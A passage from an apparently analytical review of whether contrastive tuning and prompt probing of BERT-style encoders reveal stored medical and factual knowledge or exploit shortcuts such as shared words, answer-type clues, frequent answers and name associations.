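Before the subtraction, osteoporosis is the nearest answer. Its first number differs from the query's by 2, but both vectors point almost straight along the first axis, so the difference barely affects the cosine. After the subtraction, the difference affects the cosine much more, and hepatitis B is nearest.

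The subtraction used no information about drugs or diseases, and adding (10, 0) back would undo it. So whatever linked the query to hepatitis B was already in the vectors. But if the labels "Hepatitis B" and "Osteoporosis" were swapped, the same subtraction would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Such a rearrangement can raise a score over thousands of queries only if the differences it uncovers carry information about the right answers.

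### Alignment, uniformity and whitening

Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, describe the arrangement of an encoder's vectors with two measures, both taken after scaling every vector to length 1:

alignment = E ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖²

uniformity = log E exp(−2 ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²)

E is the average over matching pairs x and x⁺ in the first formula and over random pairs x and y in the second. Lower is better for both measures. Alignment is low when matching texts lie close together, and uniformity is low when random texts lie far apart. Untuned BERT has good alignment but poor uniformity, because its sentence representations lie close together whether or not the sentences have similar meanings.

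The InfoNCE loss favours both properties. As the number of texts in a batch grows, the loss approaches the sum of two terms, one that pulls matching texts together and one that pushes all texts apart. Gao and colleagues show that for m texts with vectors hᵢ, the second term can never be smaller than

(1 / τm²) Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢ · hⱼ

The double sum is the squared length of the sum of all the vectors, so the expression equals |h̄|²/τ, where h̄ is the average vector. Training can shrink this term only by shortening the average vector, as the subtraction did in the example. If the dot products are all positive, as they mostly are before tuning, a smaller sum also limits how much the vectors can concentrate along any single direction.

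A method called whitening rearranges the vectors without training the network at all. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, start from the vectors xᵢ of a set of unlabelled sentences. They compute the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary together. They then split Σ into UΛUᵀ, where U is a rotation and Λ lists the variance along each rotated axis. The new vectors are

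x̃ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) U Λ^(−1/2)

Whitening subtracts the average, rotates the axes so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Su and colleagues argue that cosine similarity assumes coordinates of this kind, and that BERT's raw vectors don't have them. The operation is reversible as long as no coordinate is dropped.

Su and colleagues tested whitening on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The score is the Spearman correlation between these ratings and the cosines, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order. On the STS Benchmark, whitening raised BERT's score from 0.590 to 0.682 when they computed μ and Σ from another dataset, and to 0.713 when they used the benchmark's own sentences without the ratings. With the other dataset, scores on five more tests rose by 0.03 to 0.04, and the score on a seventh,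 SICK-R, fell very slightly. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) reports that whitening also improved document retrieval, in one case by 24 percent.

Whitening is a useful comparison for contrastive tuning because it can't add facts. Gao and colleagues' tuning method, SimCSE, passes each of a million Wikipedia sentences through the encoder twice with dropout on. Dropout here sets a random 10 percent of the numbers inside the network to zero, so the two passes give slightly different vectors. These two vectors form the matching pair, and the other sentences in the batch serve as mismatches. The table shows average scores over seven similarity tests for BERT and for RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT.

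| Model | Untuned | Whitened | SimCSE | Share of SimCSE's gain from whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.567 | 0.663 | 0.763 | 49 percent |
| RoBERTa | 0.566 | 0.617 | 0.766 | 26 percent |

A change of scale and axes is thus enough to produce half of BERT's gain and a quarter of RoBERTa's. The rest may not be new knowledge either, because tuning can adjust every layer of the network, while whitening applies one linear formula to every text. Gao and colleagues also found that whitening improves uniformity but worsens alignment, whereas SimCSE keeps alignment steady.

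### Mirror-BERT

Liu and colleagues developed Mirror-BERT, the method that Contrastive-Probe adapts, at the same time as SimCSE. Mirror-BERT needs only 10,000 strings, which can be words, medical names or sentences. It automatically duplicates each string to form a matching pair.

Two kinds of noise, dropout and span masking, make the copies differ. Span masking replaces a few consecutive characters in one copy with a blank, so "Economist Paul Krugman" becomes "Econ [blank] Paul Krugman". People can usually still tell what a sentence means after such a change, and the tuning trains the encoder to give both copies similar vectors. Liu and colleagues use only dropout for single words, which are too short to mask.

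Each pass through the data took 50 steps, with 200 strings per batch, and lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Liu and colleagues made one pass for sentences and two for words. Before tuning, RoBERTa's average score on the seven similarity tests was 0.180 when they averaged its token vectors and 0.289 when they used the start token's vector. After tuning, it was 0.753, close to the 0.754 of Sentence-BERT, which its developers had trained on about a million labelled sentence pairs.

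Liu and colleagues then switched off each kind of noise in turn. In the table, the scores for the untuned and tuned models use the same type of sentence vector.

| Tuning | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.493 | 0.289 |
| No noise | 0.651 | 0.682 |
| Dropout only | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| Span masking only | 0.726 | 0.732 |
| Both | 0.744 | 0.753 |

Adding some noise matters more than which kind is used. RoBERTa's score rose slightly, to 0.764, when Liu and colleagues replaced dropout with a method that switches off whole attention heads, the parts of each layer that combine information from different tokens.

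The most informative run added no noise, so the two copies of each sentence were identical and their similarity was always 1. The loss could therefore only push different sentences apart, yet this alone produced 85 percent of RoBERTa's gain and 63 percent of BERT's. Such training gives the encoder no signal about which pieces of text belong together, so it can hardly be learning facts from these pairs.

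Pushing representations apart can also make them worse. In another test, Liu and colleagues kept dropout on but zeroed the same numbers for both copies, which made the copies identical again. RoBERTa's score on one of the seven tests was 0.452, compared with 0.562 without dropout and 0.648 with normal dropout. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern with BERT on the STS Benchmark, where the scores were 0.436, 0.711 and 0.825, in the same order. In both of their runs with identical copies, uniformity improved but alignment got much worse. Matching pairs seem to need some noise to keep similar texts together while the rest spread out.

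### Isotropy scores

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to a more even spread of the vectors. They measure this with an isotropy score for a set of vectors V:

IS(V) = min_c Σ_v exp(c · v) / max_c Σ_v exp(c · v)

The vector c has length 1 and can point in any direction, but the software tries only a limited set. The score is close to 1 if the vectors are spread evenly, because every direction then gives a similar sum, and close to 0 if they crowd around one direction.

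| BERT | Words | Medical names | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.169 | 0.205 | 0.222 |
| Mirror-BERT | 0.599 | 0.252 | 0.265 |
| Mirror-BERT without noise | 0.825 | 0.170 | 0.255 |

Tuning raised the score in all three cases. It also shortened the average sentence vector from 6.93 to 5.57, as expected from the lower bound on the loss. Liu and colleagues write that without noise, isotropy increased only for words, but their figures also show an increase for sentences, from 0.222 to 0.255.

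Isotropy can't be the full explanation, however. The sentence vectors were almost equally isotropic with noise (0.265) and without it (0.255), yet the similarity score was 0.744 with noise and 0.651 without. Spreading the vectors out helps only if texts with similar meanings stay close together, and BERT had learned which texts have similar meanings before the tuning began.

### Tuning on random letters and digits

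The clearest test of the first premise uses text that can't contain facts. Liu and colleagues tuned BERT on strings of random letters and digits instead of English words. They tested it on Multi-SimLex, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. As with sentences, the score is the correlation between the ratings and the cosines.

Untuned BERT scored 0.267 with averaged token vectors and 0.105 with the start token. The tuned models use the start token, so 0.105 is the like-for-like baseline, but 0.267 is the untuned model's best score. For each baseline, the table gives the gain from tuning on random strings as a share of the gain from tuning on real words.

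| Tuning data | Score | Share of gain from 0.267 | Share of gain from 0.105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, standard learning rate | 0.393 | 44 percent | 64 percent |
| Random strings, higher learning rate | 0.481 | 74 percent | 83 percent |
| 10,000 frequent English words | 0.556 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

So between 44 and 83 percent of the gain did not require meaningful text. The higher figures come from comparing random strings at a raised learning rate with real words at the standard one, which favours the random strings. Liu and colleagues tried the higher rate when choosing their settings and judged the standard rate better overall, so raising it might not have helped the real words much. But they warn that their settings may not be best for every case.

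Random strings contain no information about which English words are alike, so if BERT ranks pairs of real words better after being tuned on such strings, that information must come from pre-training. The tuning probably helps because random strings pass through the same layers as real words, so pushing their vectors apart also weakens the direction that all inputs share. Liu and colleagues report similar trends with sentences but give no figures.

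In *Non-Linguistic Supervision for Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings*, Jian, Gao and Vosoughi (2022) trained an encoder on the usual contrastive task with sentences and, at the same time, on a similar task with unrelated images or sounds. Its vectors did better on seven tests of sentence similarity than those of an encoder trained on sentences alone. The encoder could not have learned what the sentences meant from the images or sounds, so some of what contrastive tuning teaches must be a general skill of separating inputs.

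### More text and different text

Liu and colleagues found that scores peaked at 10,000 to 20,000 examples and then declined, and that further passes through the data did not help. If tuning taught facts, more text should teach more of them. They conclude that tuning "rewires" existing knowledge.

The fall in scores with larger tuning sets is weak evidence in the case of words, because the larger sets also contained rarer words. When Liu and colleagues divided the 100,000 most frequent English words into ten groups and tuned on each separately, the more frequent groups tended to give better results, so the decline for words may come from the choice of examples. This doesn't explain the decline for medical names and sentences, which were drawn at random.

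Gains also depend on the original model. Tuning a multilingual BERT raised its score for comparing English and French words from 0.163 to 0.454, but its score for English and Hebrew rose only from 0.071 to 0.133. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model encoded little information about Hebrew words before tuning. That fits with rearrangement, which can't bring out distinctions that the vectors don't contain.

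The source of the text makes a small difference. Tuning on sentences from the STS Benchmark, Wikipedia and a collection of inference exercises gave similar results on sentence similarity. On a test that asks whether a passage answers a question, BERT scored 0.674 after tuning on that test's own sentences and 0.665 after tuning on sentences from the STS Benchmark. With single words, the scores were 0.556 for real vocabulary and 0.481 for random strings, which suggests that real vocabulary works better, at least at the rates that Liu and colleagues tried.

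For Contrastive-Probe, the evidence that the tuning text doesn't matter is weaker. Meng and colleagues compare Wikipedia with PubMed only in a footnote, without scores, and they say in their limitations section that different tuning corpora can lead to some variation. The swap shows that the gain doesn't depend on research papers, but it doesn't remove medical text the way random strings remove English, because Wikipedia also covers medicine.

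### Generative models

Since 2025 researchers have found similar effects in generative models, though with larger tuning sets. In *Scaling Language-Centric Omnimodal Representation Learning*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that processes text, images, sound and video. They detached its language component, tuned it contrastively on pairs of sentences and put it back. Before the tuning, the vectors for each of the four kinds of input were close together. Afterwards the vectors for images, sound and video had spread out as well as those for text, although the tuning had used only text.

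The sentence pairs can't have taught the model what any particular picture shows. Xiao and colleagues describe the tuning as a "lightweight activation mechanism" more than a source of new knowledge. However, people had labeled their pairs by marking which sentence follows from which.

Xiao and colleagues also varied what the model learned before tuning. Models that were better at generation also had better vectors after tuning. In one experiment, they gave a model extra generative training on scanned documents in Southeast Asian languages, then applied the same amount of text-only contrastive tuning. The model became better at retrieving documents in those languages, and the knowledge behind that gain came from the generative training.

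In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the same contrastive tuning to base models and to versions that had gone through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. In all four pairs, the two versions scored within 0.2 points of each other on a multilingual benchmark. But Qwen3-0.6B, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning, scored 41.5 on the same benchmark, while its base version scored 53.5. It did slightly better than the base version on two other benchmarks. So the results of the tuning still depend on the model it starts from.

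Chan and colleagues also found that contrastive tuning made the overall layout of the paired models' vectors more similar, but the models still differed in which vectors were nearest neighbours. A readout that ranks candidates by similarity depends on those neighbours, so two tuned models can have almost the same average score and still return different answers.

How much tuning rearranges the representations may also depend on the type of tuning. In *LLM2Vec-Gen*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026) argue that SimCSE largely preserves the local arrangement of a model's vectors, while tuning on labelled pairs reorganises them around the labels. Their own method leaves the model's weights unchanged. They append ten trainable tokens to a question and train these, along with two small extra layers, to predict the vector of the answer the model would write. The training set has 160,000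 questions, and the model writes all the answers.

With Qwen3-8B, this raised the average score on a benchmark of 41 tasks to 61.9, from 56.8 for a version tuned with SimCSE. The score for grouping texts by topic rose from 40.6 to 49.8, but the score for retrieval, the task closest to ranking answers to a factual query, rose only from 42.7 to 43.3. BehnamGhader and colleagues also report improvements of up to 35.6 percent on a separate benchmark where finding the right document takes reasoning.

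Of this newer work, *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) comes closest to testing factual knowledge, though its method isn't contrastive. Zhang and colleagues trained nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families on 8,000 short texts, with a loss that rewards a model for predicting any suitable synonym of the next word. For example, the loss rewards "attached" and "put" as well as "placed" in "this sticker can be placed here". The synonyms come from the model's own predictions.

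The models trained this way did better on multiple-choice science questions than models trained on the same texts in the ordinary way. Both groups had seen the same facts, so the texts' content can't explain the difference. The models trained this way did no better on questions about everyday common sense.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a control with random words in place of the synonyms. It did worse than the real synonyms in every area they report for it, and its results on word and sentence meaning declined as the random sets received more weight. This is consistent with the experiment with random strings, because those strings contain no information about English, while random "synonyms" give the model false information about which words are interchangeable.

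### From similar words to medical facts

The random-string experiment is strong evidence about word similarity, which is different from recall. BERT can score well on Multi-SimLex by placing similar words, such as "car" and "vehicle", close together. To answer a MedLAMA query, it must link different kinds of things, such as a drug and the disease it prevents. An encoder could group antiviral drugs together, and viral infections together, without recording which drug prevents which infection.

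Meng and colleagues did not report a run with random strings on MedLAMA. Their method pairs the two halves of a sentence, whereas Mirror-BERT pairs two copies of one text. The halves of a random string, unlike those of a real sentence, contain no information about each other.

Real sentences can therefore teach the encoder the form of a query, which random strings can't, even if the sentences contain none of the tested facts. From "Most antibiotics have no effect on" and "viruses", the encoder can learn to place the vector of an unfinished sentence near the vectors of phrases that would complete it. This is a new skill, and it helps on MedLAMA. The first premise still holds, because it concerns only facts about the drugs, genes and diseases in the test. But the tuning may have done more than make the existing vectors easier to read.

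To help separate these possibilities, researchers could shuffle the endings of the PubMed sentences so that each beginning is paired with the ending of a different sentence. The encoder would see the same medical vocabulary and the same kinds of fragments, but the pairs would no longer show which fragments belong together. If BioBERT still reached about 15 percent, the gain could not depend on the real pairings. A much lower score would be harder to interpret, because false pairs might themselves hurt performance, as the random synonyms did.

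## Correct answers that need no stored fact

The second premise is that the probe could not have found the correct answers without the facts. This is false whenever the probe can use a shortcut, which is a way to reach a correct answer without the fact. Four shortcuts matter for tests like MedLAMA.

Some queries share a word with their answer, as "Magnesium Chloride may prevent ____" does with "Magnesium Deficiency".

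The wording of a query can also reveal the type of answer. A query that ends in "mapped to gene ____" needs an answer like "ERBB2 Gene", so a model can rule out every drug and disease in the candidate set, whatever the subject is.

A model can score well on some types of question by always giving the most common answer. In LAMA, French is the right answer to 60 percent of the questions about native languages, and Antarctica is the right answer to 72 percent of the questions about continents.

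Finally, a name can suggest an answer through its associations. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, imagine a quiz contestant who correctly names French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the contestant answers "Italian". The contestant scores 50 percent, but the second answer suggests that the first was a guess based on the name Jean.

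### Filtering out shared words

To build MedLAMA's hard set, Meng and colleagues used software that first looks for answers whose words all appear in the query, and drops the query if more than a tenth of its right answers match. No query has more than ten answers, so a single match is nearly always enough to drop it.

It then drops queries with a ROUGE-L score above 0.1. ROUGE-L measures overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. In its usual form, the score is

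ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

where L is the length of that sequence and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. "Magnesium Chloride may prevent" has four words, "Magnesium Deficiency" has two, and they share one, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. By this formula, one shared word is enough to remove a query whenever query and answer have fewer than 20 words between them.

The filter does not remove clues to the answer's type. Meng and colleagues give "Invasive Papillary Breast Carcinoma disease mapped to gene ____" as an example of a hard query, and "ERBB2 Gene" is among the answers. If "gene" counted as a shared word, the score would be 0.2. The software must have ignored the match, perhaps because of the capital letter or because it compared only the subject with the answer.

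Part of a word can also hint at the answer to a hard query. "Entecavir may prevent ____" counts as hard because the answer, "Hepatitis B", shares no words with it. But names of antiviral drugs end in "-vir" by convention, which suggests a viral infection.

BERT loses half of its acc@10 on the hard set, from 6.96 to 3.27 percent, while PubMedBERT loses about a tenth, from 24.31 to 21.74. In percentage points the losses are much closer, at 3.7 and 2.6, and all nine models lose between 1.7 and 4.3. Roughly speaking, the full score is an average over hard and easy queries, so

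full − hard = e × (easy − hard)

where e is the share of easy queries. Suppose e were 15 percent. BERT would then score about 28 percent on easy queries and 3 percent on hard ones, and PubMedBERT about 39 and 22 percent. BERT can match words without any medical training. It has little else to go on, so easy queries account for much more of its score.

After tuning, BioBERT scores 12.59 percent on the hard set. Before tuning, it scored 3.03 percent on the full set, and nobody has reported its score on the hard set. Unless that score was higher than 3.03 percent, tuning gained at least 9.5 points on queries without shared words. The shared-word shortcut therefore explains only a small part of the gain.

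### Names that look alike

An encoder can also match names that look alike but are not identical. Liu and colleagues tested entity linking, which matches names to a medical vocabulary, on several datasets. The table gives the percentage of names matched correctly at the first attempt. The names in NCBI and BC5CDR come from scientific papers, and those in AskAPatient and COMETA come from online health forums.

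| Encoder | NCBI | BC5CDR, diseases | AskAPatient | COMETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untuned | 67.6 | 81.5 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| BERT, Mirror-BERT | 87.2 | 92.1 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| PubMedBERT, untuned | 77.8 | 89.0 | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| PubMedBERT, Mirror-BERT | 90.9 | 93.0 | 59.0 | 60.3 |
| SapBERT | 92.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 65.9 |

On scientific names, tuned PubMedBERT comes within about a point of SapBERT, which was trained on millions of medical synonyms. On forum names, it trails by 11.5 and 5.6 points. Liu and colleagues explain that scientific papers tend to use similar-looking names for the same thing, while forum users may write "HCQ" or "Plaquenil" for hydroxychloroquine. They conclude that tuning made PubMedBERT a "very good surface-form encoder", meaning it is good at comparing how names are written, and that harder synonyms require outside knowledge.

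The results for BERT support this reading. After tuning, BERT scores within a point of PubMedBERT on the diseases in BC5CDR, although it had no special training on medical papers. If the task depended on medical knowledge, the gap between the two models should be larger.

Contrastive-Probe uses a similar loss, and the answers printed by Meng and colleagues show signs of the same behaviour. For the gene that encodes the protein tuberin, PubMedBERT's top five answers are "TSC2 Gene", "SKA2 Gene", "TSPY1 Gene", "Tuberin" and "TSC1 Gene". The top answer is right and shares no words with "tuberin", so matching words can't explain it. "Tuberin" copies the query. "TSC1 Gene" has a similar name to the right answer, but the two genes are also medically related, since a fault in either causes tuberous sclerosis. The list alone can't show whether the encoder used the similar name or the medical link.

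Literal matching is also a problem for encoders built to search documents. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that these encoders are biased toward short texts, early positions and literal matches, and can therefore rank other texts above those that contain the factual evidence.

### Association without a relation

fastText, the simple system that slightly outscored BERT on LAMA when both had lists of candidates, works by association alone. Dufter and colleagues average its fixed vectors for the parts of the subject's name, do the same for each candidate, and choose the candidate with the highest cosine similarity. The relation plays no part except through the list of candidates.

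For the question of who Steve Jobs works for, fastText returns Apple, while BERT returns Microsoft. But fastText also returns Google as the developer of Internet Explorer, which BERT answers correctly, and Malta as the country that Malta maintains diplomatic relations with. Its vectors reflect which names are associated in Wikipedia, but not how they are related.

fastText needed a vocabulary of about half a million entries to match BERT, which has about 30,000. With only 30,000 entries, fastText scored 16.4 percent, which is lower than the score from always naming the most frequent answer. Dufter and colleagues found that BERT copes well with names it has to assemble from several pieces, but fastText does worse on them.

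The fastText control shows that association can produce a score of about 40 percent once a list supplies the type of answer. This result does not show that BERT works the same way, and fastText is not a knowledge-free control, because it learned its associations from text.

Dufter and colleagues also tried to read facts out of untuned BERT by similarity. They gave it subjects and candidates without any surrounding sentence and averaged the resulting vectors. The scores in every layer were well below those from filling in templates. Meng and colleagues' comparison lacks a similar score, for an untuned encoder with candidates ranked by cosine similarity. Dufter and colleagues' result suggests that changing the readout without tuning would not have been enough, though BERT was given no query and the facts were not medical.

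MedLAMA's candidate set mixes entities of all types, which makes association less useful. The names associated with a drug include its manufacturer and its side effects as well as the disease it treats. Meng and colleagues found that earlier retrieval methods did much worse without a list restricted by type. They did not test static vectors on MedLAMA, though Dufter and colleagues trained theirs in only about five hours on an ordinary server.

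*Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) found that associations affect contrastively trained encoders too. It tested eight document-search encoders with facts from LAMA, measuring how strongly each model favored the usual answer over an alternative when predicting words, and then how it ranked passages containing one or the other. The more strongly a model favored the usual answer, the higher it ranked the passage with that answer, even if the passage stated the wrong relation. Stored information can thus affect similarity rankings, which helps the case for stored knowledge, but a high ranking may reflect an association between two names rather than the fact that connects them.

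### Educated guesses

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced WIKI-UNI, a set of facts with the same 41 relations as LAMA, to measure the effect of frequent answers. In LAMA, the five most common answers for each relation cover 48 percent of the facts on average. In WIKI-UNI, every answer to a relation occurs equally often, and the top five cover 8 percent.

The larger BERT spread its answers only slightly more widely on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA, though it should have spread them more. Its five most frequent answers for each relation made up 58 percent of its predictions on LAMA and 52 percent on WIKI-UNI. Its precision fell from 30.4 percent on LAMA to 16.5 percent on WIKI-UNI.

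Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, as in "____ was born in ____". In more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions for the second blank had a correlation above 0.6 with its predictions when the subject was shown. They conclude that BERT mostly guesses from the template and that the subject only adjusts the guess.

That conclusion is too strong for the facts that BERT still gets right. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score only 1.7 percent on WIKI-UNI, a tenth of BERT's score. BERT's score may also have fallen from 30.4 percent because WIKI-UNI, where all answers are equally frequent, contains more obscure answers, which BERT may not have learned.

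Frequent answers can even make a worse template score higher. For the relation between people and their places of work, BERT's precision was 11.0 percent with the template "used to work in" and 40.3 percent with "was born in". The second template is about birthplace, but BERT's default answers to it are closer to the frequent answers in LAMA.

Cao and colleagues also gave BERT ten solved examples before each question. Precision rose from 30.4 to 36.2 percent, mainly because BERT more often gave the right type of answer. The examples hardly helped it choose between answers of the same type, such as two cities. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer ranked higher than before for 33 percent of the questions, the same for 35 percent and lower for 31 percent.

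Contrastive tuning might work in the same way, by teaching an encoder what type of phrase completes a query. This could be tested on MedLAMA by comparing how correct answers rank among candidates of the same type before and after tuning. If the correct gene ranked higher among the genes after tuning, then tuning would be doing more than identifying the type.

### Helpful names

Poerner and colleagues removed two groups of questions from LAMA. They first deleted every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". These made up 12 percent of all questions and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. They then tested BERT on people's names with prompts such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____". If the correct answer to the original question was among BERT's top three answers for either the first or the last name, they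 deleted that question too.

| Accuracy (percent) | Original questions | Without answers in names | Without either kind of helpful name |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| E-BERT-replace | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

BERT loses nine points, almost a third of its score. E-BERT-replace is the same BERT, but it receives one vector for each person or thing instead of the pieces of the name. These vectors come from a separate system trained on Wikipedia's text and links, and a linear formula converts them into a form BERT can use. E-BERT-replace cannot rely on spelling, and its score barely changes. For five French-speaking actors, BERT gave the native languages as French, Italian, Albanian, Spanish and English, while E-BERT-replace gave French for all five. However, the new vectors add knowledge of their own, so E-BERT-replace's score of 28.2 percent does not measure what BERT had stored.

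Generative models can learn the same habit. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), researchers trained models on data in which a person's surname predicted some attribute with a set probability. When the link was strong, the models tended to give the attribute that went with the surname even when asked about people who were not in the data. Methods for detecting made-up answers also became less accurate as the link grew stronger.

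In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network for differences between recalling a fact and answering in other ways. They built separate test sets for exact recall, rules of thumb such as judging by a name, guesswork and ordinary language modelling. Recall depended mainly on components in the middle layers, while rules of thumb and guesses depended on components in late layers, at the last token of the query. Activity inside a model may therefore show how it reached a correct answer, which the answer alone doesn't show.

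### Prompts tuned on known facts

A probe trained on known facts has more ways to exploit regularities. AutoPrompt (Shin et al., 2020) uses up to 1,000 known facts per relation to search for five tokens to put between the subject and the blank. The resulting prompt need not make sense. For the position a person held, it is the person's name followed by "explorers voting municipal → consecrated ____".

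Zhong, Friedman and Chen went a step further with OptiPrompt, which replaces the tokens with vectors that can take any value. For each relation r, training looks for the vectors v₁ to vₘ that minimise

L = −(1 / |Dᵣ|) Σ log P(o | s, v₁, …, vₘ)

Dᵣ is the set of known pairs of subject s and object o, and P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct object at the blank. Training adjusts only the vectors and leaves the model's weights fixed. On LAMA, the smaller BERT's accuracy was 48.6 percent with OptiPrompt, 42.2 percent with AutoPrompt, and 31.1 percent with hand-written prompts.

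Tuning facts such as Dante's birthplace can help a program guess test answers such as John Donne's, even though none of the tuning facts were in the test. Zhong and colleagues showed this by fitting two simple programs to the tuning facts, without any language model. The first always named the most common answer for each relation and scored 17.3 percent on LAMA. The second, a Naive Bayes classifier, also used how often each word in a subject's name occurs with each answer, and scored 24.6 percent.

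The classifier did especially well where the subject's name hints at the answer. On the relation "member of", it scored 59.6 percent, while always guessing the most common answer scores 2.2 percent. Subjects with "football" in their names, for instance, usually belong to FIFA. On manufacturers it scored 62 percent by learning, for example, that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

Zhong and colleagues then used two controls to test whether prompts can exploit such regularities. In the random-model control, they replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, so any correct answer had to come from the tuning facts. AutoPrompt scored 0 percent. OptiPrompt scored 19.9 percent on a slightly reduced test, compared with 50.8 percent on the real BERT. Nearly all of OptiPrompt's correct answers on the random model came from giving the most common answer.

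The random-embeddings control replaces only the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. Each token's new vector is arbitrary but stays the same wherever the token appears, so prompt tuning can still learn which tokens go with which answers. With these random vectors, OptiPrompt reached 45.8 percent on the "member of" relation, far more than it could get by always predicting the most common answer.

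AutoPrompt's score of 0 percent with random weights doesn't show that its gains come from stored facts, because tuning may exploit regularities better when the model is trained. With the trained BERT, the prompt about positions produced "bishop" for every person in the test, yet accuracy on that relation rose to 27.2 percent, from 8.0 percent with the hand-written prompt.

Zhong and colleagues used these results to split LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if the Naive Bayes classifier predicts it, or if a BERT with random weights or random embeddings predicts it after training on the tuning facts. All other facts are hard.

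| Facts | Hand-written prompts | Mined and paraphrased prompts | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt scores 11.1 points higher than hand-written prompts overall, but 26.7 points higher on easy facts and only 2.4 on hard ones. Easy facts make up 31 percent of the test, so they contribute about 0.31 × 26.7 = 8.3 points to the gain, and hard facts contribute about 0.69 × 2.4 = 1.7 points. These add up to less than 11.1 because the published scores are averages over relations of different sizes. About five-sixths of AutoPrompt's gain comes from facts that a program could predict without pre-training.

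Moving from AutoPrompt to OptiPrompt, by contrast, raises accuracy by 7.4 points on easy facts and 6.3 on hard ones. These gains add about 2.3 and 4.3 points to the total. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from hard facts, so OptiPrompt does seem to bring out more of what BERT stored.

Relations in which each answer belongs to one subject, such as "capital of", have almost no regularities to learn, so they help check whether tuning improves the recall of stored facts. Hand-written prompts scored 68.0 percent on them, compared with 58.0 percent for AutoPrompt and 59.6 percent for OptiPrompt. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for these relations and that tuning has trouble finding the ones that do.

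Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the split has limits. BERT may have stored an easy fact that a simpler program can also guess, and some hard facts may follow from regularities that their three programs missed. So the 2.4 points are an estimate of what AutoPrompt added by recall, not a strict bound.

### Shortcuts that need no labels

Contrastive-Probe tunes on raw sentences, so it has no list of known answers from which to learn that "bishop" is a good guess or that football associations belong to FIFA. Most of AutoPrompt's gain came from that kind of learning.

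The four shortcuts, however, don't depend on labelled facts. Hand-written prompts involve no tuning, yet they also scored much better on easy facts than on hard ones. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, hid the subjects of LAMA's questions and measured how evenly a model spread its preference over its top ten answers. Equal preference would give about 2.3. Hand-written prompts gave 2.08 and P-tuning, a method similar to OptiPrompt, gave 1.75. The bias toward certain answers exists without tuning, though tuning on known facts makes it worse. Wang and colleagues trace it mainly to pre-training.

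A contrastively tuned encoder could place a common disease like hypertension close to many different queries. This bias would raise its score wherever hypertension is also a common answer in MedLAMA.

The templates can also give the method clues to the answer's type, because they contain words such as "gene" and "tissue". For two queries about genes, nine of the ten answers that Meng and colleagues print for PubMedBERT end in "Gene". How much this helps depends on the number of candidates of each type. If there were 50 candidate tissues and one right answer, ten random guesses would include it 20 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent if there were 5,000 candidate genes.

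Hiding the subject would measure the combined effect of the template and frequent answers, because the encoder would receive only "The gene product ____ is encoded by gene ____". Meng and colleagues do not report this test.

The method can also use shared words and the associations of names, because both are in the query itself. The hard set controls for most shared words but not for associations.

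### When the shortcut is itself knowledge

A defender of the inference can reply that many shortcuts depend on pre-training. BERT had to learn from text that Jean is a French name, and Poerner and colleagues relied on such learned associations when they used BERT's own answers to find names that hint at the answer. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) likewise traces such predictions to properties of the training data. If tuning makes such an association easier to read out, the gain comes from something the model had stored. Shared words are the likely exception, since even a network with random weights gives the same token the same starting vector.

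The reply supports only the conclusion that BioBERT had stored regularities about medicine, which is weaker than Meng and colleagues' conclusion that it had stored the particular facts in the test. An encoder that links "-vir" with viral infections could rank the same ten infections highest for every antiviral drug. If hepatitis B were among the ten, acc@10 would count the query about entecavir as correct.

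Comparing drugs of the same class could show whether an encoder has stored facts about each drug or only a general regularity, such as that antivirals treat viral infections. Entecavir and oseltamivir are both antivirals, but entecavir treats hepatitis B and oseltamivir treats influenza. An encoder with only the regularity would give both drugs much the same list of infections, while one with the facts should rank hepatitis B higher for entecavir and influenza higher for oseltamivir.

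## Where the model ends and the probe begins

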